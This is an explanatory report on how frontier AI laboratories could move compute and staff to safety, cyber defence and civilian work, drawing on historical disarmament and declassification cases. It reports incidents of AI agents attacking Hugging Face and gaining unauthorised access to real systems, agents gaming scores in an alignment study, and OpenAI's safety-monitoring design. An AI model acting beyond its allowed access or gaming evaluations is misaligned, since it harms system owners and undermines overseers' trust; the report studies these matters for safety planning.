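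The Energy Department also had no rule for deciding when to stop. By 2007 a senior Russian atomic energy official had told GAO that the programme had lost its purpose because Russia's economy was strong. The State Department had identified institutes that no longer needed American help, but the Energy Department was still funding 35 projects at 17 of them. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*, Russia's president ordered withdrawal from the ISTC in August 2010, and the centre moved from Moscow to Kazakhstan in 2015. The Moscow Times (2011) reported that arms control advocates still valued the grants for creating contacts between Russian and Western scientists, which were hard to replace.

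### Megatons to Megawatts

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to between 3% and 5% for most power stations and to around 90% for weapons. Lowering it again is easy, because a plant only has to mix weapons uranium with a much larger amount of less enriched uranium. Under a February 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of uranium from its weapons stocks, enough for about 20,000 warheads. Each tonne made almost 29 tonnes of reactor fuel.

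Russia did the blending and shipped the fuel to the United States. The buyer was the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which the US government set up and then privatised in 1998. USEC paid for the fuel as though Russia had made it in the usual way. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013), it paid cash for the enrichment work and gave Russia an equal amount of natural uranium. USEC then sold the fuel to American utilities.

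The first shipment arrived in 1995 and the last in December 2013. Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Shipment Completes Megatons to Megawatts Program* (2013) puts the total price at $8 billion, or about $16,000 for each kilogram of weapons uranium. World Nuclear News' *Megatons to Megawatts program concludes* says that the fuel supplied nearly 10% of US electricity over the programme's last fifteen years. The Energy Information Administration estimates that the fuel met about a third of American reactors' enrichment needs over the whole programme. Nuclear power supplies about a fifth of the country's electricity, so this estimate implies a share nearer 7%. The 10% figure leaves out the slow early years, which may explain some of the gap.

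The arrangement lasted twenty years, through three American presidencies and wars in Kosovo and Georgia that badly strained relations with Moscow. It survived in large part because the buyer wanted the product. USEC (2013) called the programme "commercially financed", meaning that utilities' money paid for the purchases and Congress didn't have to vote for them every year. Utilities were ready customers, since the United States had opened nuclear power to private firms in 1954 and their reactors could burn this fuel like any other. Russia earned hard currency from material that would otherwise have cost money to guard, and it was paid only when it delivered. Each side therefore had a reason to complete the next shipment, whatever it thought of the other's foreign policy.

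In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium, mostly by turning it into reactor fuel. But plutonium fuel costs more to make than ordinary uranium fuel, so no utility would buy it without a subsidy. Russia suspended the agreement in 2016, and the United States abandoned its half-built fuel plant two years later. Politics contributed to the failure, but the uranium deal had continued through political disputes too.

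The uranium deal relied on government help as well as the market. The U.S. Code (2014) provides for a committee, chaired by a National Security Council official, to monitor the negotiations over price and delivery. Imported fuel also competed with American producers, and Congress required the president to report annually on the harm to them, as the Office of Nuclear Fuel Supply Security's *HEU Agreement* explains. Russia had trouble selling the natural uranium it received, so in 1999 the US government spent $325 million buying some of it to keep deliveries going.

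A commercial buyer also has no particular interest in disarmament. In 2011, USEC signed a contract to keep buying Russian fuel until 2022, none of it from warheads. Deliveries would initially rise to about half the old volume. American utilities had grown used to a Russian supplier, and Congress did not ban the imports until 2024.

### Laser guide stars

Air of uneven temperature bends starlight, which makes stars twinkle and blurs the pictures from even large telescopes on the ground. The American astronomer Horace Babcock proposed a remedy in 1953, now called adaptive optics. Hundreds of times a second, a sensor measures how the air has distorted the light from a bright star, and a computer bends a flexible mirror to cancel the distortion. The method needs a bright star that appears very close to whatever the astronomer wants to see, and most parts of the sky don't have one.

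American military researchers solved this problem in secret in the early 1980s by making artificial stars. They pointed a laser at the sky and used the light returned from the upper atmosphere as their reference. In 1982 the physicist William Happer proposed using the laser to light up a layer of sodium atoms about 90 kilometres above the ground. The Pentagon wanted sharper pictures of Soviet satellites and also hoped to send laser beams through the atmosphere to destroy missiles. Teams at an Air Force site in New Mexico and at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built working systems.

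Two French astronomers, Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie, had the same idea independently and published it in 1985. For several more years, civilian astronomers worked on a problem that military researchers had largely solved. In May 1991, when the Cold War was ending and the Pentagon had less need for secrecy, it released most of the research, and Robert Fugate of the Air Force presented the results at a meeting of American astronomers.

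Releasing the findings cost almost nothing because the defence budget had already paid for them, but using them was slower and more expensive. Observatories had to raise money for their own lasers, mirrors and computers, and the Keck telescope in Hawaii began regular scientific work with a laser guide star only in 2004. Andrea Ghez's group used the system to follow stars around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, work for which she shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics. Eye doctors use a version of adaptive optics, without the artificial star, to photograph single cells in the retina.

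It's hard to say how much the declassification added, since the basic idea was already in print. Astronomers gained proof that it worked and years of engineering experience, which probably saved them a lot of time and some expensive mistakes. They would have gained more if the Pentagon had released the work in 1985, when the French paper had already revealed the central secret.

### Whether the old use can return

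A conversion is worth more if it's hard to undo. A simple test is how long it would take to return a resource to its old use, what that would cost, and whether outsiders would notice. Historical conversions vary widely on this test, and AI conversions would be relatively easy to undo.

| Resource | What a return to the old use would take |
|---|---|
| Fort Detrick's buildings | New staff, new equipment and a breach of the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons |
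| Weapons scientists | A better offer, since most had kept their posts |
| Blended uranium | An enrichment plant, and after export the fuel itself |
| Laser guide stars | Nothing, because the armed forces never stopped using them |
| An AI laboratory's chips | New instructions, often within hours or days |
| Model weights | Nothing, if the laboratory still has a copy |

Raising natural uranium to reactor grade takes roughly three quarters of the work needed to reach weapons grade. A country with large enrichment plants that blends its weapons uranium down to reactor fuel is therefore much closer to a bomb than if it had only natural uranium. Even so, enriching the fuel back to weapons grade would have been costly, slow and hard to hide at that scale. Shipping the fuel to America and burning it there made the change practically permanent.

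Model weights have no equivalent of blending weapons-grade uranium into reactor fuel. A company can fine-tune a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it normally keeps the earlier version, and people with the weights can often train the refusals away. Someone can also use one copy of a model to protect a hospital while someone else uses another to attack a power grid, whereas a kilogram of uranium cannot be in a warhead and a reactor at the same time. An announcement that a model is now used in medicine or public administration is therefore weak evidence of how else it is used, unless someone controls who can run it and for what.

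The Soviet Union had stopped making uranium for weapons before the 1993 agreement, so each shipment reduced a fixed stock. A frontier laboratory, by contrast, keeps making stronger models. If it gives last year's model to universities while training the next one at full speed, it has redirected a model it was about to replace anyway. Pacing development would make such a gift more meaningful, because the older model would stay near the frontier for longer.

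Published findings are a more promising case. Nobody could have made laser guide stars secret again after 1991, and a laboratory that publishes a method for catching deceptive behaviour in models can't take it back either. The laboratory can also keep using the method itself. But a finding that helps an attacker is as impossible to recall as published weights. The Pentagon could release its optics research safely because most of the benefit went to astronomy and eye imaging. Much AI safety research needs a closer look before publication, since a detailed account of how a safeguard fails may also help people defeat it.

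The most durable results of redirecting AI development would probably be those outside the laboratory. Repaired software stays repaired after the model that found the flaw is returned to commercial use, although later versions of the software will have new flaws. A vaccine or a stronger hospital network also lasts. Chips and researchers can return to the AI race within weeks, so a redirection that might end early should start with work that is useful as soon as each piece is finished. A ten-year research programme needs stronger protection, such as a contract that the laboratory can't cancel when a rival releases a better model.

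## What an AI laboratory can move, how much and when

No frontier laboratory appears to have published a conversion plan, though one could fit on a few pages. OpenAI and Anthropic both moved people and machines in 2026, and the causes of their delays help show what a plan needs.

### Taking stock of compute

Compute comes first in the inventory because it is the largest expense and fairly easy to count. The Institute for Progress wants companies to disclose how they use compute, in five categories that would also suit a plan: pretraining; reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and software scores its attempts; other training after pretraining; research that involves no training, such as designing experiments; and commercial inference, or running finished models for customers. A laboratory should add a separate line for safety research and monitoring, because these categories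 don't show them separately.

A laboratory can move compute out of large pretraining runs more easily than into them. A large pretraining run needs tens of thousands of chips close together, on a network fast enough for them to work as one machine. The same cluster can run thousands of small experiments or serve customers with no new hardware. Chips bought to serve customers may sit in smaller groups in several regions, which makes them hard to combine for a large training run, but they can still test models or run them for a hospital. Customer demand probably falls at night, when these chips could run non-urgent safety tests without taking capacity from customers.

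Laboratories also rent several makes of chip, including some that Amazon and Google design. Engineers have to adapt software written for one make before it runs well on another.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI found that security was a bigger obstacle than the chips themselves. In July its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon restored a limited way of running code, then checked each piece of work before letting it resume. On 18 August, many jobs involving Astra, an unreleased model with strong hacking skills, were still waiting for better-isolated computing environments. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment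 jobs first, which suggests that the stoppage had interrupted some safety research.

A laboratory can switch a chip to new work within hours, but it may need weeks to build a safe place to run a dangerous model. If it expects to redirect compute to research on its strongest models, it should build that place beforehand.

### Taking stock of staff

Some skills carry over well to safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the first employees Anthropic moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards came mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. People who design reinforcement learning tasks know how models cheat on badly designed ones, which is a central alignment problem. Inference engineers know how to run a second model efficiently alongside the first, as monitoring often requires. Pretraining staff can filter harmful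 material out of the data.

Other work takes much longer to learn. Few AI engineers know how to keep out a foreign intelligence service, and even fewer can run a biology laboratory. An AI laboratory that moved researchers to vaccine development would mostly be lending them to an organisation that already has the equipment and biologists.

Head count may understate how much labour a laboratory can move, because employees now work with AI agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the company itself, found that by August its interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Moving an engineer to safety work may therefore move several times that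 person's labour, provided the budget for agents moves too. Giving a safety team more chips without more people would help less, because somebody has to judge the results.

Wilmers and colleagues also found that hiring managers increasingly emphasised autonomy and judgment over technical expertise in a particular field. If the managers are right about what the work now needs, transfers should become easier.

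The times in this table are rough estimates, based partly on what happened in 2026.

| Resource | Possible new use | Time to move | Likely cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining cluster | Safety experiments, or running models for public services | Days, or weeks for a dangerous model | Isolation and monitoring |
| Chips serving customers | Model tests and small experiments | Hours to days | Customer demand |
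| Training and inference engineers | Alignment, monitoring and safeguards | Weeks | Handing over old projects |
| Senior research leaders | Leading new safety programmes | Months | Few people can replace them |
| Unpublished safety findings | Safety work at other laboratories | Weeks | Review for possible misuse |
| Long-term compute contracts | Use by another organisation | Months to years | Contract terms |

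For each resource, the plan should record how much is in use, how much growth the laboratory already expects, the minimum the laboratory must keep, and who would receive the rest. The receiving team needs a leader and a list of projects before the transfer begins. Fort Detrick lost most of its scientists while the Army looked for someone to take over the site.

### Setting the trigger

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress published the most complete public proposal for a trigger for moving resources. Government and industry would identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move resources from that research to diffusion, safety research or resilience. The Institute defines diffusion to include both running existing models for more users and developing new applications.

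The Institute would have the guidelines drafted by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. CAISI would consult AI companies, including foreign ones, as well as chipmakers and outside testers. The guidelines would specify how much human oversight automated research needs, which lines of capability research carry less risk, and how a company should divide resources between capabilities and safety. They would also include plans for moving researchers and compute while keeping the companies commercially viable.

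The Institute doesn't think automated research justifies such a shift yet, and it isn't asking companies to commit to one. It mainly wants government and industry to rehearse their response before capabilities suddenly jump. It adds that even a "paced" version of automated research might improve models much faster than they improve today.

The plan could keep a company viable because chips that stop training the next model can earn money by running the current one. But a company left to choose would probably use most of them to serve its best-paying customers, so the guidelines would need to reserve a minimum share for safety and resilience, or for users the market doesn't serve.

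Crossing a threshold would only "trigger consideration" of moving resources. Voluntary guidelines are quicker to write and easier to revise than a law, which matters in a fast-changing field. However, the Lucas stewards' plan was not binding either, and management declined to carry it out.

The Institute leaves the thresholds for later. One option is to measure how fast a company's models are improving. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to an AP report carried by WSOC-TV, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speed-up to AI itself. If the threshold were double the previous year's pace, Anthropic would already be at or near it. But this measurement required inside access and looked back over a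 year, and a sudden acceleration could cause harm well before anyone finished measuring it.

A threshold based on human oversight might give an earlier warning. The Institute wants companies to disclose how often people review or intervene in each type of research task. If that rate fell below an agreed level for important decisions, a company would move resources. Companies would have to agree on what counts as a review, because an engineer can approve changes without reading them.

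OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, suggests requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company hopes this documentation will eventually meet the standard of a safety case, the evidence-based argument about risk that other safety-critical industries use. The rule would reverse the default, because a run would stop whenever the documentation wasn't ready, without anyone having to prove that the laboratory had breached a limit. These stops would leave chips idle at unpredictable times, so the laboratory would need a queue of safety or public-service work ready to run on them.

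Missing documentation seems the easiest of these triggers to act on, because the laboratory knows about it before it commits the compute. A speed threshold would still be useful in case the documentation became a formality.

### Ending frontier training

Some people worried about AI want a laboratory to go further and stop training stronger models. It would keep selling the models it has and spend its research budget on making them more reliable, better understood and harder to misuse. This would free far more compute than a small shift of resources, and nobody would have to agree on a threshold first. Supporters of this proposal also think governments would take warnings more seriously from a company that had stopped competing to build stronger models.

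"Stop" would need a careful definition, because a company could end pretraining and keep improving its old models through reinforcement learning, which the Institute for Progress calls a key driver of recent progress. Heavier reinforcement learning might even increase the risk, if it teaches models to pursue rewards in ways their developers don't want. Making models more reliable also makes them more capable, since a model that makes fewer mistakes can work alone for longer, including on AI research. The rule would therefore have to limit how capable the improved models could become, whatever stage of training improved them.

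A company that stopped frontier development alone would lose revenue once customers found its models out of date, which could happen in less than a year. It would then have less money for safety research and fewer strong models to study, although it could still learn a good deal from the old ones. These objections are much weaker if all the leading companies stop together. A limited shift is much easier for one company to sustain alone, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each tried parts of one.

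### What OpenAI moved

OpenAI made its best-known promise of compute in July 2023, when it set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. Fortune (2024) quotes the pledge as "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told the magazine that the team never received this compute. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both team leaders resigned.

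Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised computing capacity would quickly have become a smaller share of the company's total. The 20% was a share of what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023 and excluded anything it bought later. If a laboratory doubles its capacity every year, a fifth of its 2023 capacity is only 2.5% of its 2026 capacity.

OpenAI did pause some training in 2026, but it published little about where the freed resources went. Its August post announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff did smaller runs and tests, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* quotes Sam Altman's explanation that the company had always said it would act "if we felt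 that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". OpenAI had a written threshold for dangerous hacking skills, which Astra may have met, but the decision to pause training evidently involved a good deal of judgment.

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had shifted resources towards safety. Some accounts put the shift at 5 to 10% of compute, but OpenAI's post contains no such figure, so it is best treated as unconfirmed. The figure's meaning would also depend on whether it was a share of all compute or only research compute.

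In the post, OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass suspicious cases to AI investigators that use more compute and examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

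For every 100 chips running monitored models, OpenAI needs the equivalent of about 20 more to monitor them. In August, the monitoring applied only to training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as one called Sol, and to any use of Astra with tools, so the figure doesn't mean that a fifth of OpenAI's compute goes to safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, adds that the company said it would not bill customers for this.

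The plan should list monitoring separately because monitoring grows with the activity being monitored. A laboratory that doubled its reinforcement learning would roughly double its monitoring too, and could report a large rise in safety spending while developing stronger models faster.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost" but gave no amount.

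### What Anthropic moved

Constantin reported that when OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said it had no need to slow down. Within two weeks, Anthropic disclosed pauses of its own. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The company blamed weak operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

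Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped external hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its internal ones. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the time the company told the public.

The larger move of staff came with a delay to pretraining, which Anthropic announced on 30 November and which was to last at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Amodei wrote that the company had reassigned "dozens" of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and was moving "over 100 more". Mathur adds that the second group included some senior technical team leaders.

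If the two groups total 150 people, they make up about 3% of Anthropic's workforce, though a larger share of its technical staff. Anthropic didn't say how much compute went with them or whether it would fill their old jobs. If it fills them, the company will gain safety staff without giving up much capability research.

Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and was replacing outside software with its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company also held back models it had already trained, postponing full internal use of one frontier model and pausing general release of new ones.

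Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the delay was already partly known, because the prospectus Anthropic filed in October had mentioned a delay of "more than a month". Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and Anthropic released new versions of two models on 9 November. The post accepts that the company probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That seems right, but it is little evidence of how much work the company gave up.

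Anthropic also announced that it would experiment with waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Security, alignment and safety teams can use it as soon as the company clears it for internal use. They may therefore have Anthropic's best model to themselves for most of the two weeks, even if the company reallocates no chips.

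How much the two weeks slow capability research depends on how much better the new model is. Researchers can keep using the previous one, so they lose very little if the improvement is small, but the two weeks could matter if it is large. Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days.

The exemption will also be hard to apply. A better method of scoring a model's answers can both reduce cheating and improve performance, and Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic decides whether the exemption covers such work. A stricter rule would let the safety team use the new model but keep any finding that also raises capabilities out of the next training run until the fortnight ended.

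### Working out the amount

The following figures are illustrative and don't describe any company's accounts. Suppose that a laboratory spends $50 billion a year on compute, uses 60% of it for research and development, and moves 7.5% of that research compute to safety or public purposes. The amount moved is:

$50 billion × 0.60 × 0.075 = $2.25 billion a year

This is 4.5% of the laboratory's compute budget. If the 7.5% were a share of the whole budget, the amount would be $3.75 billion, so an announcement that leaves out the base could mislead people by $1.5 billion. The next table keeps the $50 billion budget and varies the other two numbers.

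| Research share of compute | 5% of research compute moved | 7.5% moved | 10% moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $1.0 billion | $1.5 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 60% | $1.5 billion | $2.25 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 80% | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $4.0 billion |

These are annual amounts. A shift of $2.25 billion a year that ended after six weeks would move only about $260 million.

Monitoring could account for much of the total. If a quarter of the $30 billion research budget paid for inference that needs monitoring, the monitoring would cost $1.5 billion at OpenAI's rate of 20%. A laboratory that counted this towards its $2.25 billion would have $750 million left for everything else.

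The receiving teams must also be able to use the compute they get. Spread over 150 people, $2.25 billion is $15 million each. At the rate of OpenAI's heaviest AI users, about $7,000 a day, one researcher would use $1.75 million over 250 working days, so the money would cover nearly 1,300 researchers. The OpenAI figure leaves out training runs and large experiments, so the actual number of researchers would be lower. Still, a laboratory that moves compute on this scale needs to plan some large safety experiments or find outside researchers who can use the rest.

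Growth in research compute soon makes up for a shift of 7.5%. If research compute doubles every year at a steady rate, the 92.5% left for capability work grows back to the old level in about six weeks. If it grows as fast as Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure did in the year to mid-2026, this takes about three weeks. A permanent shift would therefore keep capability research only a few weeks behind where it would otherwise have been, assuming that progress depends on compute alone. Moving the best researchers could delay capability research more than moving the chips would.

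By that measure, Anthropic's six-week delay is substantial. It equals about 46% of a three-month lead over American rivals and about 23% of a six-month lead over Chinese developers, or less than 12% if the lead over Chinese developers is twelve months.

Anthropic loses six weeks of its lead only if the later start delays the finished model by that long and its rivals keep working. Its engineers could recover some of the time by preparing the run more thoroughly. OpenAI had also paused work on its best models in September, so Anthropic may have lost less than six weeks of its lead.

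## Choosing the civilian and safety uses

A laboratory that frees chips and staff has to choose how to use them, and the most important problem isn't always the best choice. A cure for Alzheimer's disease would be worth more than almost any software patch, but ten thousand extra chips could do very little to bring the cure closer, while the laboratory might finish the patch this week.

### Differential technology development

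The biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors argued in *Differential Technology Development* (2022) that, as a general rule, governments and research funders should delay technologies that increase risk and speed up those that reduce it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a similar proposal about twenty years earlier.

Sandbrink and his co-authors wanted to speed up three kinds of technology. Safety technologies make a risky technology less dangerous, as alignment research does for AI. Defensive technologies limit the harm others can do with it, as software patches do. Substitutes provide much the same benefit at lower risk. For example, a biologist who needs a protein's shape can use a model built for that job instead of a general-purpose model that could also help someone plan an attack.

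The rule is about relative timing. Suppose AI models will be able to break into most hospitals' computers in two years, and hospitals need three years to secure those computers. Patients would then be exposed for a year. Finishing the repairs a year sooner or delaying the models by a year would close that gap. A project that brought both forward by a year would still leave patients exposed for a year, however good its repairs were.

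Fist, Burga and Hwang, in *Preparing for Launch*, apply this thinking to AI. They expect rapid progress on work with plenty of data or few physical obstacles, such as designing proteins or algorithms. Without steering, AI may therefore speed up AI research well before it speeds up clinical trials. They also see no law of economics or computer science that makes defences improve as fast as attacks.

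The rule depends on forecasts, and experts often disagree about them. Some virologists have made viruses more transmissible in the laboratory to prepare for pandemics, while other scientists think this work could start one.

### Four criteria

Four criteria help turn the rule into a way of comparing projects:

1. The public would benefit from the work, but the market supplies too little of it. Fist and colleagues give the examples of repeating published scientific studies and testing treatments that nobody can patent.
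2. The results help defenders more than attackers. Installing a repair does this, while publishing a list of unrepaired flaws does the opposite.
3. Somebody is ready to use the resources. Most projects need data, skilled staff or equipment as well as AI.
4. The work is unlikely to advance dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, designing pathogens or automating AI research.

The fourth criterion works better as a veto than as a score added to the others, because a large public benefit can't make up for teaching a model to design viruses. The first two criteria determine which of the remaining projects come first, and the third limits how much each project should receive.

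### Safety research

The best evidence that AI can do useful safety research comes from an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude agents work on ten kinds of model misbehavior.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that the user has disguised |
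| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it "knows" to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
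| Reward hacking | Satisfies a measure of the goal instead of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then tested the trained model. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results. The rules barred them from copying answers from a stronger model or using the test questions, and a monitoring model read their code before each run.

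The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five tests, which penalises a method that works on only some of them. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third would have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%.

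According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The comparison with human researchers overstates the agents' advantage. Chen and colleagues collected ideas for seven of the ten failures from 28 people with AI safety experience, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the people could not revise their ideas after a test, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods and kept the best. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also inflates the result, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

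On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%, but the human figure is an average of six researchers' proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one, so the best human method must have closed roughly two thirds of the gap. The difference in cost may matter more. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, not counting the chip it trained on, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

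Agents can only improve what somebody knows how to measure, and some of the worst failures may be too rare or too new to have a test. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements survive a long stretch of further reinforcement learning. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry that automated research on hard-to-judge alignment problems could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. A laboratory would then wrongly believe that its next model was safe. By contrast, a monitor could detect cheating in Anthropic's study. It flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

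Training for the experiment needed very little computing power. At half an hour each, 1,601 training runs take about 800 chip-hours, which a cluster of 10,000 chips could supply in five minutes, though testing the results and running Claude would add to this. Good tests and people who can judge the results are evidently scarcer than chips for this kind of work. Studying failures that only appear after a model has worked alone for days would need much longer runs, and is a better use for a large block of redirected compute.

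Safety research meets the first criterion unevenly. Fist and colleagues estimate that it makes up about 2% of published AI papers and received roughly $100 million a year in funding before the laboratories' transfers of 2026. However, a company that sells chatbots already has good reason to make them harder to trick. It is less likely to develop tests for rare failures, which other laboratories could use too, without outside encouragement.

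### Cyber defence

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which approved organisations use its Claude Mythos models to find flaws in important software before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic reported in a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

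Mozilla has staff who can repair its code, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, called maintainers, who have struggled to keep up. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects and publishes running totals on a dashboard. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserved the May totals for reports and repairs, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals.

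| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had repaired 12% of the reported flaws by November, up from 6% in May, but the backlog had roughly tripled. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a lower count by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a security company, who found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic withholds many details until a disclosure period ends, which might explain part of the difference. By either count, fewer than 2% of the possible flaws have led to a known repair.

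Some of the repairs would have happened anyway. VulnCheck found 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them.

Outside security firms reviewed only 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and examined 34. He concluded that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor ones.

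Reports also come from many people outside Glasswing. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives up to 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Only 43 of the 400 or so vulnerability reports in the past year led to a published vulnerability. The rest took similar effort, because it is often harder to rule out an exploit than to demonstrate one. Curl has stopped paying rewards for bug reports, and Google suspended its own open-source reward scheme in October, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*.

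A finished repair protects nobody until users install it. Kumari's *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* describes an estimate by IBM and Red Hat that a hypothetical flaw in a common Java tool could affect 285,000 business applications and take 5.7 million engineering hours to fix, or 20 hours per application.

Laboratories could help most by sending maintainers fewer and better reports, preferably with a tested fix attached. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Anthropic has said it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed. The company also announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos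 5 to more defenders* (2026). But the fund consists of credits for using AI, and maintainers mostly need skilled people.

AI can both find and repair software flaws. Anthropic's business customers used an ordinary Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and complains that Anthropic asks people to trust it without releasing details. If he is right about Mythos, that strengthens the case for assigning redirected engineers to repairs, because defenders can already find more flaws than they can fix.

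### Biology and medicine

Vaccines for diseases that haven't appeared yet easily meet the first criterion, since nobody can sell them today. But designing a vaccine can be the quickest part of making one. Moderna finalised the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of the virus's genome being published, and US regulators authorised it that December. Human trials and manufacturing took up most of those eleven months, so even a perfect AI model for vaccine design would have saved almost none of that time. Operation Warp Speed, the US vaccine programme, saved time by paying companies to make doses before the trials had finished. Fist and colleagues also credit the programme with simplifying regulation.

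AI could help more by choosing better drug candidates, because about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. To learn which ones will fail, a model needs records of past failures. Companies and regulators keep many of these records confidential, a problem that a laboratory can't solve by adding chips.

Early detection seems a safer first investment than vaccine design because an attacker would gain little from detection work. Health agencies can sequence the genetic material in sewage to look for unknown pathogens, and AI can help sort the results. Agencies still have to collect samples, run sequencing machines and decide what to do when a warning arrives.

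AlphaFold is the best example for an applied system to follow. Google DeepMind released its predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, so that any biologist could look one up instead of spending months measuring it. The system does one job and can't write malware or run a research project. Training the 2020 version took the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics chips for a few weeks, which is tiny by a frontier laboratory's standards. The training also relied on roughly 170,000 protein structures that scientists had measured and shared over five decades. Few other fields have a public collection as good, so building one may be a better use of money than training another model.

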